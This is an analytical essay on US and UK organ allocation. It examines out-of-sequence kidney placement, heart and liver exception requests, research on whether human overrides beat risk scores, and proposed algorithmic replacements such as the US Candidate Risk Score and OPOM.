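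The best evidence for the organisations' position comes from Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*. They trained a model on 19,695 donors to predict whether the kidneys would go unused, then tested it on 6,090 others. One version used the donor's medical details and the refusals received by the time surgeons clamped the blood vessels. Its average predicted risk of non-use was 22% for donors whose kidneys were allocated in order, 40% for those with a kidney allocated out of sequence, and 72% for those whose kidneys went unused.

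The organisations tend to skip patients for kidneys that are harder to place. But Guan and colleagues point out that they can't tell what would have happened to those kidneys without skipping. The records also include attempts to place a kidney out of sequence only if the kidney is transplanted, which makes skipping look more successful than it is. On the other hand, if some of the unused kidneys had also gone through open offers, the organisations were trying to place even harder kidneys than the study suggests.

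The kidney pairs studied by Yu and colleagues are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that skipping saves organs. In every pair, a hospital had accepted one of the donor's kidneys through the ordinary list, typically for the patient in ninth place. In 2024 the organisation typically started skipping at position 28 for the other kidney, after about ten hospitals had received offers. Poor donor quality can't easily explain this, because the first kidney was accepted so quickly. Only 14% of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, though an organisation in a hurry might be expected to try there.

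Two kidneys from one donor can still differ in ways the records don't include, such as a damaged artery or a cyst. Such differences may have mattered in the study, where 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to connect. A hospital may also not want to take the same risk twice. The pairs are good evidence that organisations skip patients for kidneys from usable donors, but they don't prove that following the list would have placed the second kidney in time.

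Recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 16% lower among those who received a kidney out of sequence, but the confidence interval ran from 30% lower to 2% higher. Letting hospitals choose the recipient therefore had no clear medical benefit.

### The federal response

On 21 February 2025, HRSA (2025) ordered the transplant network to produce a plan to stop non-compliant allocation. The network had to define what counts as an offer, audit the use of the "other" code and propose a way to show the public how often patients are skipped. HRSA also objected to offers made by phone and text message, which the matching system does not record.

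In its directive, HRSA rejected the organisations' main legal argument, which relied on section 121.7(f) of the federal rules. This provision allows departures from the list to keep an organ from going to waste, but HRSA reads it as applying only to transplant hospitals. If a hospital has received an organ that the intended patient cannot use, it may give the organ to another suitable patient, but only if that particular organ would otherwise go to waste. On this reading, a procurement organisation has no authority to make an open offer and must offer organs to individual patients rather than hospitals. Even the Illinois hospital would have had trouble relying on the exception, because another surgeon was asking for the kidney.

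HRSA launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation on 27 August 2025, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also began sending each procurement organisation a monthly compliance report. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives a median out-of-sequence rate of 15.5% across organisations for the year to November 2025, with 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers and 4.9% for hearts.

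Those figures include months before the dashboard. By early 2026 the national rate was about 9%, according to a New York Times report quoted in aritang's *Good news for the weekend*. The timing suggests that scrutiny reduced skipping, but some of the drop may come from changes in coding. In one type of open offer, hospitals enter ordinary refusals for the patients above the eventual recipient, so no bypass code appears. HRSA warned in June 2025 that non-compliant allocation might shift to forms its measure doesn't capture.

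If skipping had been saving many kidneys, waste should have risen as skipping declined. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compares the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. The table groups kidneys by the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a score where lower numbers predict that a kidney will work for longer. The last two columns combine results that the article gives separately by donor race.

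| Kidney score | Out of sequence, before | Out of sequence, after | Recovered kidneys transplanted, before | Recovered kidneys transplanted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 (best) | 8.0% | 5.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 21–34 | 13.5% | 9.5% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| 35–85 | 24.8% | 20.4% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| 86–100 (worst) | 29.6% | 30.7% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The number of unused kidneys fell from 9,083 to 8,047, which is encouraging, but other things changed too. The network revised the score at the start of the second year, which moved many kidneys between the rows. Organisations also recovered 1,191 fewer kidneys, and if they stopped recovering the least promising ones, fewer would have gone unused anyway. Most importantly, the second year ended only two months after the dashboard appeared, so it misses much of the fall to 9%, and discards in 2026 will be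 a better test.

There is no good evidence that either the skipping or the crackdown caused the fall in donation. The number of deceased kidney donors dropped from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Axios links the drop to safety scandals, including reports of organ removal from donors who still showed signs of life, after which thousands of people left the donor registers. The decline in recovered kidneys began in June, before the dashboard. Ladin and Kulkarni suggest that skipping may have reduced trust and donation, but only as a possibility to investigate.

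### Published rules for hard-to-place organs

Banning open offers doesn't solve the problem that prompted them, because kidneys still deteriorate while hospitals refuse them. HRSA says no expedited procedure is currently approved. A working group drafted one for hard-to-place kidneys, and officials were reviewing it in January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026).

In *Out of Sequence Offers* (2026), the Stanford economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth argue that the order of patients should change as information arrives. The match run ranks patients before anyone has seen a biopsy, so a young donor's kidney with bad results is still offered first to young patients who are waiting for a better one. Ashlagi and Roth propose an "adaptive list", in which a published protocol would determine after each refusal who should receive the next offer, given what is now known about the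 organ. That patient would then be next in line, so nobody would need to make an exception.

When a hospital turns a kidney down for several patients at once, the problem is probably the kidney. The chance that the kidney will go unused rises from 28% to 35% after one such refusal before recovery, and to 88% after refusals of this kind from five hospitals. It falls to 12% after a refusal for a single patient, perhaps because the surgeon has decided that the kidney is usable but wrong for that person. A protocol could use these early signals to trigger faster placement automatically.

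Ashlagi and Roth suggest that once a kidney meets the trigger, it should be offered to several hospitals at a time and go to the highest-priority patient whose hospital accepts. The UK similarly offers a kidney to every centre after a few refusals related to the organ. But the UK has only 12 centres, compared with more than 200 in the US, so American organisations would need to limit the size of each batch. Surgeons would also spend time on organs that then go to someone else. The plan could conflict with HRSA's directive, which told the network to prohibit "batched organ offers", though making offers to named patients in ranked order would at least prevent a hospital from choosing which patient gets the kidney.

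The criterion for expediting a kidney matters. Guan and colleagues, including Ashlagi, note that an earlier project expedited kidneys based on the donor score alone and failed to increase their use. Ashlagi and Roth want different regions to test different rules and to record every offer, including open offers that nobody accepts.

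## Do human overrides improve on the rankings they replace?

An override helps when the person making it knows something important that the ranking leaves out, and people seem to overestimate how often they have such knowledge. In one large American city, 90% of bail judges did worse than a risk score when they overruled it. Exceptions in heart allocation have a better record. Patients with exceptions are in much more danger than patients at lower statuses, although at the top two statuses they are less likely to die waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria.

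### The broken leg

The classic argument for overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but we then hear that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so we should ignore it and expect him to stay at home.

Liver cancer poses a similar problem because MELD doesn't measure it, but it is common enough that the network wrote a rule for it. Overrides are most useful for facts too unusual to have a rule.

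Doctors also see reasons to override the formula that aren't there, and these mistakes can outnumber the correct overrides even when doctors catch nearly all the real cases. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a condition that the formula misses and that should change their rank. If doctors spot 18 of them but also wrongly see such a condition in 5% of the other 980 patients, which is 49 people, then 49 of their 67 overrides are mistakes.

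In general, overrides improve on the formula when

b × t × G > (1 − b) × f × C

Here b is the share of patients with a real broken leg, t is the share of those cases that people spot, and f is the share of other patients in whom they wrongly see one. G is the average gain from a correct override, and C is the average cost of a mistaken one. If G and C are equal in the example, overrides do more good than harm only if f is below 1.8%.

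US hospitals requested exceptions for 38% of heart candidates, far more than rare circumstances could explain. Either the tiers used to rank heart candidates leave out something common, or many of the requests are unwarranted.

Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

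These comparisons don't show whether overrides help, because they mostly test unaided human judgement against a formula. A doctor who overrides has usually seen the score and can accept it in most cases. Even a doctor who predicts worse than the formula overall could improve on it by overriding it only when the reason is very clear.

### Do heart exceptions go to patients in equal danger?

A doctor who requests a heart exception has to believe that the patient's urgency and potential to benefit are comparable to those of other candidates at the requested status. If doctors are right about this, patients with exceptions should die while waiting at about the same rate as other candidates at that status.

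In *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023) checked this for 17,116 adults who joined the US list between November 2018 and December 2022. They counted as deaths both patients who died and patients who left the list because they were too sick or medically unsuitable for a transplant. The table gives each group's rates as multiples of the rates at status 6.

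| Heart status | Deaths, standard criteria | Deaths, exception | Transplants, standard criteria | Transplants, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

At status 1, patients with exceptions died at a rate 28% lower than patients who met the standard criteria, and at status 2 the rate was 24% lower. This counts against the exceptions, because both groups received hearts equally fast. Some hearts therefore went to patients who were less likely to die without one. (After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, the difference at status 1 was just short of statistical significance.)

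At statuses 3 and 4, by contrast, patients with exceptions died at rates 51% and 57% higher than other patients at the same status, so if anything they deserved more priority than they got.

Coemans and colleagues conclude that even patients placed in the top tiers by exception are ranked roughly correctly. A status 1 exception patient is less likely to die than a standard status 1 patient, but about three times as likely to die as a standard status 2 patient. The same pattern holds one tier down, so a lower tier would not fit either group of exception patients better.

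This seems right to me as a reading of the averages, and the alternative to an exception makes the case stronger.

Most patients who moved up to a status 2 exception after joining the list came from status 4 or status 6, where standard patients die at less than a fifth of the rate of these exception patients. Leaving them in their earlier status would have understated their risk of death far more than the exception overstated it.

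The standard criteria for the heart tiers seem to miss a common kind of case. People born with heart defects made up 12% of first listings by exception at status 3, but only 1% of those under the standard criteria. Patients with abnormally stiff or thickened heart muscle were also overrepresented among the exceptions. Pumps often don't suit these hearts well, so these patients can be very sick without receiving the treatment that would qualify them.

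### What else could explain the lower death rate?

Coemans and colleagues measured deaths per day of waiting, counting only the days before transplant, so that a group wouldn't look healthier just because its patients got hearts sooner. A simple count of deaths would favor groups with quick transplants, because a patient who gets a heart after five days has only five days in which to die on the list. Faster transplantation also can't explain a gap in death rates between two groups that received hearts at the same rate.

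But the death rates mainly show who would have died within days or weeks, because the waits were short. The median time to transplant was 5 days for status 1 exceptions and 13 days for status 2 exceptions. A patient who was certain to die in six months without a transplant would therefore look safe in these records.

The boards later denied some of the exception patients' requests, and Coemans and colleagues couldn't separate those patients from the rest. The boards denied about 6% of requests at the top two statuses. If the denied patients accounted for 6% of the waiting time and none of them died, the approved patients' death rates would still be 23% and 19% lower than those of standard patients, so denials explain only a small part of the gap.

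Whether an exception is justified also depends on why the hospital requested it. Ahn and colleagues mention highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would attack hearts from most donors. These patients may need extra priority to have a fair chance at the few hearts that suit them, even if they are no more likely than others to die this week. Comparing death rates would wrongly count such an exception as a mistake. Coemans and colleagues had no information on why hospitals had made their requests.

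Predicted risk offers a check that doesn't depend on waiting time. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, calculated a risk score for heart transplant candidates from blood tests and the use of certain devices. The score runs up to 50, and about a fifth of the patients used to develop it scored 40 or more.

| | Status 1, standard criteria | Status 1, exception | Status 2, standard criteria | Status 2, exception |
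|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 163 | 178 | 687 | 1,115 |
| Median score | 50 | 45 | 46 | 42 |
| Score below 40 | 2% | 33% | 19% | 41% |
| Score below 20 | 0% | 11% | 3% | 11% |

Most exception patients at the top two statuses had high scores, and their doctors had good reason to request exceptions. But the average also includes the roughly one in nine who scored below 20, which is hard to reconcile with a place near the top of the list.

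A doctor could argue that a low score doesn't rule out serious danger, since exceptions are meant for patients whose risk the usual measurements miss. Fatma and colleagues tested whether the score works less well for exception patients. At the top two statuses, it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 68% of the time among exception patients and 72% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hidden dangers are therefore unlikely to be common in this group, but a score that gets almost a third of pairs wrong could miss a few. The lower death rates that Coemans and colleagues observed are consistent with the low scores.

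The review boards distinguish only slightly between the two kinds of request. Ahn and colleagues report that the median score at listing was 39 for patients whose requests the boards always approved and 36 for patients with at least one denial.

### Liver exceptions

*Fair is fair* (Parent and Caplan, 2017) cites evidence that exception points inflate liver patients' scores, with liver cancer as the most prominent example. A patient with an inflated score is less likely to die waiting than other patients with the same score. The 2020 analysis of exceptions for other conditions was more favourable, at least nationally.

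Deaths on the waiting list are an incomplete measure for cancer patients, because someone removed from the list when their tumour has grown too far for a transplant may live for months afterwards. A fair comparison has to count these removals as well as deaths.

### The UK appeals panel

The best results for patients outside the standard criteria come from the United Kingdom. Its National Appeals Panel considers people who don't qualify for the liver list under the ordinary rules. Each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, and approval normally takes four votes.

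*The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined every appeal from 2011 to 2020. The panel approved 118 of 139 adults, and 95 of those approved received a transplant. Among these recipients, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. The national figures for adults having a planned first transplant are about 95% and 83%.

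These patients were difficult cases. One in five was on a ventilator at the time of transplant, a quarter needed kidney support, and one in five had already had at least one liver transplant. But their median age was only 39, and Hakeem and colleagues had no matched group of standard patients to compare them with, so the panel's patients may have done well partly because they were young.

Survival after a transplant also doesn't show who needed the liver most. Suppose one patient has a 90% chance of living five years with a transplant and 70% without, while another has 75% with and 10% without. Choosing the first patient produces better survival figures, but a transplant would raise the second patient's chance by more than three times as much. The panel does consider need, and can approve patients whose risk of dying within a year without a transplant is above 9%, or whose quality of life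 is poor despite treatment. Need is hardly in doubt, at least for the 44 of the 95 who had super-urgent status, which the UK reserves for people likely to die within hours or days.

The survival figures are measured from the operation, so they leave out the 23 approved patients who never had one. Two of these patients died on the waiting list, and ten deteriorated too far to stay on it.

Unlike a US heart exception, the panel's approval lets a patient onto the list without automatically moving them up it. Once listed, non-urgent patients compete under the same rules as everyone else. The panel's record is therefore good evidence that people can find suitable patients whom the eligibility rules exclude, but weaker evidence that they can rank patients better than a formula.

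### The outcome nobody sees

The panel declined 19 adults, most of them with cancer, and none received a transplant after the appeal. If some would have done as well as the approved patients, refusing them was a mistake, but no one could tell from any record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Likewise, a heart recipient's records can't show how long the patient would have lived without the transplant.

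Courts have the same difficulty. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge jails someone with a low risk score, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Leaving jailed defendants out of the comparison doesn't help, because that tests the score only on people a judge also considered safe. If judges have any skill, this makes the score look better than it is.

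### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this for bail decisions. Their 2023 working paper, which has the same main results, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

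A lenient judge will see more released defendants miss court or get arrested again, however good the judge's predictions are. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the comparison is with the 85% whom the algorithm scores as safest. A positive ΔM means the judge's choices made the predictions worse.

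Calculating the algorithm's rate required an estimate of how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and 13% of those released misbehave. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The method fails if the last few defendants, whom almost no judge releases, are much more dangerous than the trend implies. But without the random assignment, the records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

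Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which cases to override.

The better and worse judges overruled the score about equally often and for similar defendants, so they seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

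The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of the best 10%, so it would be hard to let only those judges overrule the score. Experience and politics don't distinguish them from the other judges. The only clear difference is that they are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly shown or not shown a risk score's recommendation. Because the two groups of defendants were alike, the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released. So if showing the score increased the share who were released and stayed out of trouble, it must have reduced the share given unnecessary bail by the same amount, even though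 nobody can tell which individuals didn't need bail.

The judges went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, and seeing it made no detectable difference to their accuracy. If they had followed the score alone, they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score with its own cut-off, which was harsher than the judges'. A harsher cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the ranking is excellent. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. The fixed-rate comparison is the closer match for organs, because the number of hearts doesn't depend on the allocation rule, which only determines who gets them.

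### Managers, doctors and case lists

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You* reports that the data covered 300,000 hires. The test increased new workers' time in the job by about 15%. But managers who hired against its recommendations more often made worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants who did so less often.

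Rejected applicants leave no employment record, so Hoffman and colleagues couldn't compare each hire with the person turned down. Comparing managers who faced similar applicants avoids much of this problem. If overrides mostly reflected good private information, the managers who made more of them should have had better staff. But a comparison based on how long hires stayed would underrate any managers who were looking for other qualities.

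Evidence about doctors is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from treatment guidelines. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

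People with local knowledge can also outperform an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either a manager or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Algorithmic assignment reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The experiment tested replacing managers, not letting them overrule a ranking, but it avoids the selection problem because the agency could see whether each case finished on time regardless of who assigned it.

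### Child-welfare screeners

The clearest case of people catching a formula's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score calculated from public records to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and apparently noticed when the score didn't fit.

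The recalculated score also reduces the selection problem, because researchers can use it to identify which recommendations came from faulty inputs without knowing what later happened to the children. It can't show whether staff were right to overrule a correctly calculated score, which is the more common situation.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. If staff had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20%. With the staff's decisions, it was 9%. In interviews, the workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

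A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. If the algorithm was overestimating the danger to Black children, the staff corrected an error, but if the risks differed, they may have missed some children who needed help. The effect on accuracy was less clear than the effect on the gap. Still, the staff narrowed the gap, which is the opposite of what people who fear biased overrides would expect, and they could check each score against an account of the case that the algorithm didn't have.

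## How would automated allocation work, and why should it be more consistent?

A formula gives two patients with the same data the same priority, regardless of which hospital they attend or how well their doctors argue. This is the main reason to expect automation to be more consistent than review boards, but it doesn't show that the priorities are right. The proposals range from scores that use blood tests to predict the risk of death to models of the public's moral judgements. The best-tested proposal is a score for heart patients that identifies those in danger better than the current tiers do, though nobody yet knows how many lives it would save.

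### The argument from consistency

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues argue that an algorithm should reach the same decision about any two patients with identical features. Review boards can't guarantee that, because their decisions can depend on which reviewers are on the panel.

An algorithm also applies its stated weights exactly, and to every patient. Suppose a guideline says urgency counts for 70% of a patient's priority and predicted survival for 30%. A committee that has just heard a hopeful account of one patient's prospects might give survival far more than 30% without noticing.

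A hospital can send a representative to argue for its patient on a liver appeal call, and an eloquent doctor may win a case that another would lose. A formula's ranking also doesn't depend on how well a doctor argues. But hospitals still choose treatments and enter data, so a determined doctor can try to influence those instead.

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues say nobody should use an algorithm if evidence shows it is less accurate or consistent than people. Their survey participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker above empathy and interpretability. Yet participants who expected AI to be more consistent were not detectably more willing to accept it. Their acceptance depended more on whether they thought it would dehumanise care, miss the nuances of a case or be biased.

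### Someone chooses the weights

For example, two patients might each have scores out of 100 for urgency and for predicted survival after a transplant. Patient A has 80 for urgency and 50 for survival, and Patient B has 60 for urgency and 95 for survival.

| Weight on urgency / survival | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 71 | 70.5 | A |
| 65 / 35 | 69.5 | 72.25 | B |

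Both rules are consistent, but they pick different patients. The order reverses when the weight on urgency falls below 69.2%. Blood tests can't determine whether the weight should be above or below that threshold, because the choice depends on how much a higher risk of dying should count against a better chance of doing well.

The ranking also depends on how the designers scale each factor. If they measured survival over one year instead of five, the two patients' survival scores might be 85 and 97 instead of 50 and 95. Patient A would then lead by 81.5 to 71.1 at the 70/30 weights, and would still lead at 65/35.

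In close cases, small measurement errors can also decide the order. If A's urgency came out as 79 instead of 80, A would score 70.3 at the 70/30 weights and fall behind B. Repeating a blood test the next morning could easily change A's urgency by that much. A formula removes the variation between reviewers but not the variation in the measurements, so two equally sick patients can still get different priorities.

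### Programmed aims and past decisions

In a top-down system, designers state the aims and weights, as in the example. Critics worry that such a system is too rigid for medical decisions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues agree that it would be hard to write one for ending life support, which depends on judgements about future quality of life. They think organ allocation is more suitable because transplant bodies already publish their criteria, and urgency and survival are easier to quantify.

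In a bottom-up system, a machine-learning model learns to reproduce past human decisions. Nobody has to agree on weights, since the model infers them from what committees did. But it also learns the committees' biases. Training it on many committees could dilute the quirks of any one of them, though not a bias they share. If the network wanted to improve access for some group, designers would have to add a top-down rule, because past decisions wouldn't reflect that goal. The survey participants were split over which approach they preferred.

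UNOS researchers built a small bottom-up system for liver exceptions, described in *A Collaborative AI Framework to Improve the MELD Exception Request Policy Process* (Placona, Noreen and Carrico, 2019). They used 2,794 approved requests that fell outside the standard diagnoses. Their model used the words in the doctor's account to predict the score the doctor had requested, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that account but rare in others. It explained 43% of the variation in those scores. It was better at picking out the highest tenth of requests, ranking a request from that group above one from outside it 88% of the time.

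The model learned only from approvals, so it could not learn when to refuse. It also predicted what doctors ask for, which may differ from what patients need. A hospital that knew which words raised the prediction could use them. Placona and colleagues concluded that such models should inform reviewers without replacing them, for instance by flagging unusually high requests.

### Replacing heart tiers with blood tests

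The heart tiers are an obvious target for a top-down score because they use patients' treatment to estimate how sick they are, and the resulting order is sometimes wrong. William Parker, a physician at the University of Chicago, and colleagues found that status 5 patients had worse survival than status 4 patients, while survival did not differ significantly between statuses 4 and 6. Most status 5 patients had kidney failure and were waiting for a kidney as well as a heart, according to Medscape's *Novel Strategy Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation*.

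To compare a score with the tiers, researchers usually report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many deaths a score would catch, and how many survivors it would wrongly flag, as the cut-off for "high risk" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUC = P(patient who died scored higher) + ½ P(the two scores were equal)

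P is the probability that, in a random pair of patients where one died and one survived, the ranking puts the one who died at higher risk. This is the same quantity as the c-statistic for MELD. Tossing a coin gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Tiers do badly on this measure partly because they produce so many ties. Suppose two patients who died were at statuses 1 and 2, and three survivors were at statuses 2, 2 and 4. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The tiers order four correctly and tie on two, and each tie counts as half, so their AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that also ranked the patients within status 2 correctly would have an AUC of 1.

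*Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant* (Zhang, Narang and Jasseron, 2024) introduced the US Candidate Risk Score, adapted from one used in France. The study included 16,905 adults who joined the heart list from 2019 to 2022, of whom 796 died without a transplant. For predicting death within six weeks of listing, the new score had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the French score and 0.68 for the six statuses.

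The inputs were five blood measurements and two kinds of mechanical support: a durable implanted pump, and temporary support from ECMO or a surgically placed pump. When Zhang and colleagues also counted balloon pumps and pumps inserted through a blood vessel as temporary support, the effect size fell by 54%. Patients on those two devices were evidently in much less danger than patients on ECMO with similar blood results. This could be because hospitals used the devices to gain priority, or because doctors used them for milder illness.

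The score doesn't need elaborate AI. In UChicago Medicine's *Updating allocation algorithms could help donor hearts reach the transplant patients*, Parker said he had expected deep learning to be much more accurate, but an ordinary regression predicted deaths well and was easier to understand.

### Correcting for patients who got hearts

The network's heart committee discussed the score in March 2024 and wanted to explore it further, but several members worried that implanted pumps might distort the blood results and that the score might do worse among patients competing for the same hearts. Lyden, White and Parker describe these objections in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, along with a second version of the score that responds to them.

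The hardest objection was that patients leave the records when they receive a heart, and they are generally sicker than those who stay. The remaining patients therefore make a high score look safer than it is. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to people who were likely to receive a heart but hadn't yet. For example, if eight of ten equally sick patients get hearts in the first week, each of the other two counts as five people. If one of those two then dies, the model estimates that five of the ten would have died without a transplant. This works only if the data capture the differences between patients who got hearts and patients who didn't.

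Lyden and colleagues also changed what the score predicts. The second version counts both deaths and removals from the list because of worsening health. In the data for the 2025 version, 923 of the 1,688 events were removals and 765 were deaths. Counting removals makes medical sense because a patient too sick for surgery has lost the chance of a transplant. But a hospital decides when to remove a patient, so more than half of the events behind this supposedly objective score depended on a clinician's decision.

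Hospitals may not make that decision neutrally. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that removing a failing patient can keep the death out of a hospital's results. They found that about 20% of US heart candidates from 2010 to 2024 left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Hospitals recorded more than a third of these candidates as too sick and nearly a third as "Other".

### The October 2026 test

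Lyden and colleagues published the final test of the second version in JAMA in October 2026. They trained it on 21,859 patients and tested it on 8,256, according to HealthDay (2026). This simplified score uses the following data, which UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts* lists in full:

| Blood measurements | Devices |
|---|---|
| Albumin | Balloon pump |
| Bilirubin | Small pump inserted through a blood vessel |
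| Estimated kidney filtration rate | Durable implanted pump |
| BNP or NT-proBNP, released by a strained heart | ECMO or a temporary surgical pump |
| Sodium | |

Among candidates waiting on the same date, the score had a mean AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.693 for the six statuses. Out of 100 pairs in which one patient died or deteriorated and the other didn't, the score would put about 19 in the wrong order and the statuses about 31, counting each tie as half a mistake. This is a large improvement, and it is more relevant to allocation than a test at listing because it was measured among patients waiting at the same time.

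Calibration measures whether the predicted risks are the right size. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death go on to die. AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the risks, which would stay the same if every patient's risk were doubled. HealthDay reports acceptable calibration at each status, especially among patients who held their status by exception.

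This result matters for overrides because, if predicted and actual risks match among exception patients, blood tests and devices already account for much of the danger that doctors were describing. But a score could be well calibrated by giving every exception patient the group's average risk, which would be useless for ranking them. Fatma and colleagues found that the score correctly ordered 68% of pairs among exception patients at the top two statuses, which suggests that it ranks them better than a group average would but still misses a good deal.

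The researchers then re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. In the current system, the patient in first place had an 11.2% risk of death or deterioration within six weeks without a transplant. The figure was 15.7% with the new score in the current structure, and 23.0% with a purely national ranking. A higher figure is better because the first offer goes to someone in more danger. Among the people who had received hearts, 67% would have moved down the list.

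Parker said the results strongly suggest that the new policy could save more lives. The results make that likely, but the study didn't estimate how many deaths the policy would prevent, and the patient ranked first doesn't always get the heart. The study also didn't examine survival after the transplant, which could fall if hearts went to sicker people or travelled further. The researchers want a full simulation first, partly to check that patients with blood type O or implanted pumps would have fair access.

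The score may not stop hospitals from manipulating treatment either. The first version's definition of temporary support excluded balloon pumps and pumps inserted through a blood vessel, but the new version includes both as inputs. A hospital could still gain from using them if they carry enough points. Because the score also counts blood results, the gain should be smaller than under the tiers, where one device can move a patient up two statuses.

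### A liver model without exception points

The most ambitious proposal for livers would use one model to rank all patients, including those with cancer, so that nobody needed exception points. Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of an optimized prediction of mortality*, built such a model, OPOM, which predicts whether a patient will die or be removed from the waiting list within three months. Because it counts removals as well as deaths, it can give high priority to a patient with a growing tumour whose liver still works well.

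OPOM is a classification tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient's data to place the patient in a final group with an estimated risk. Five rounds of questions can produce 32 groups. The questions can differ from branch to branch, so a sodium level might matter for one kind of patient and not for another. *Smart match*, a review of AI in organ allocation, reports that the developers used 1,618,966 observations.

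In a simulation of the US system, OPOM led to about 418 fewer deaths a year than allocation by MELD, and outcomes improved for every diagnosis, region and demographic group. According to BioSpace's *MIT Sloan professors’ model decreases liver transplant candidates’ deaths by 20%*, OPOM developer Nikolaos Trichakis said that MELD relies on an "inexact approach" to exception points, and fellow developer Dimitris Bertsimas put the reduction in deaths at 20%.

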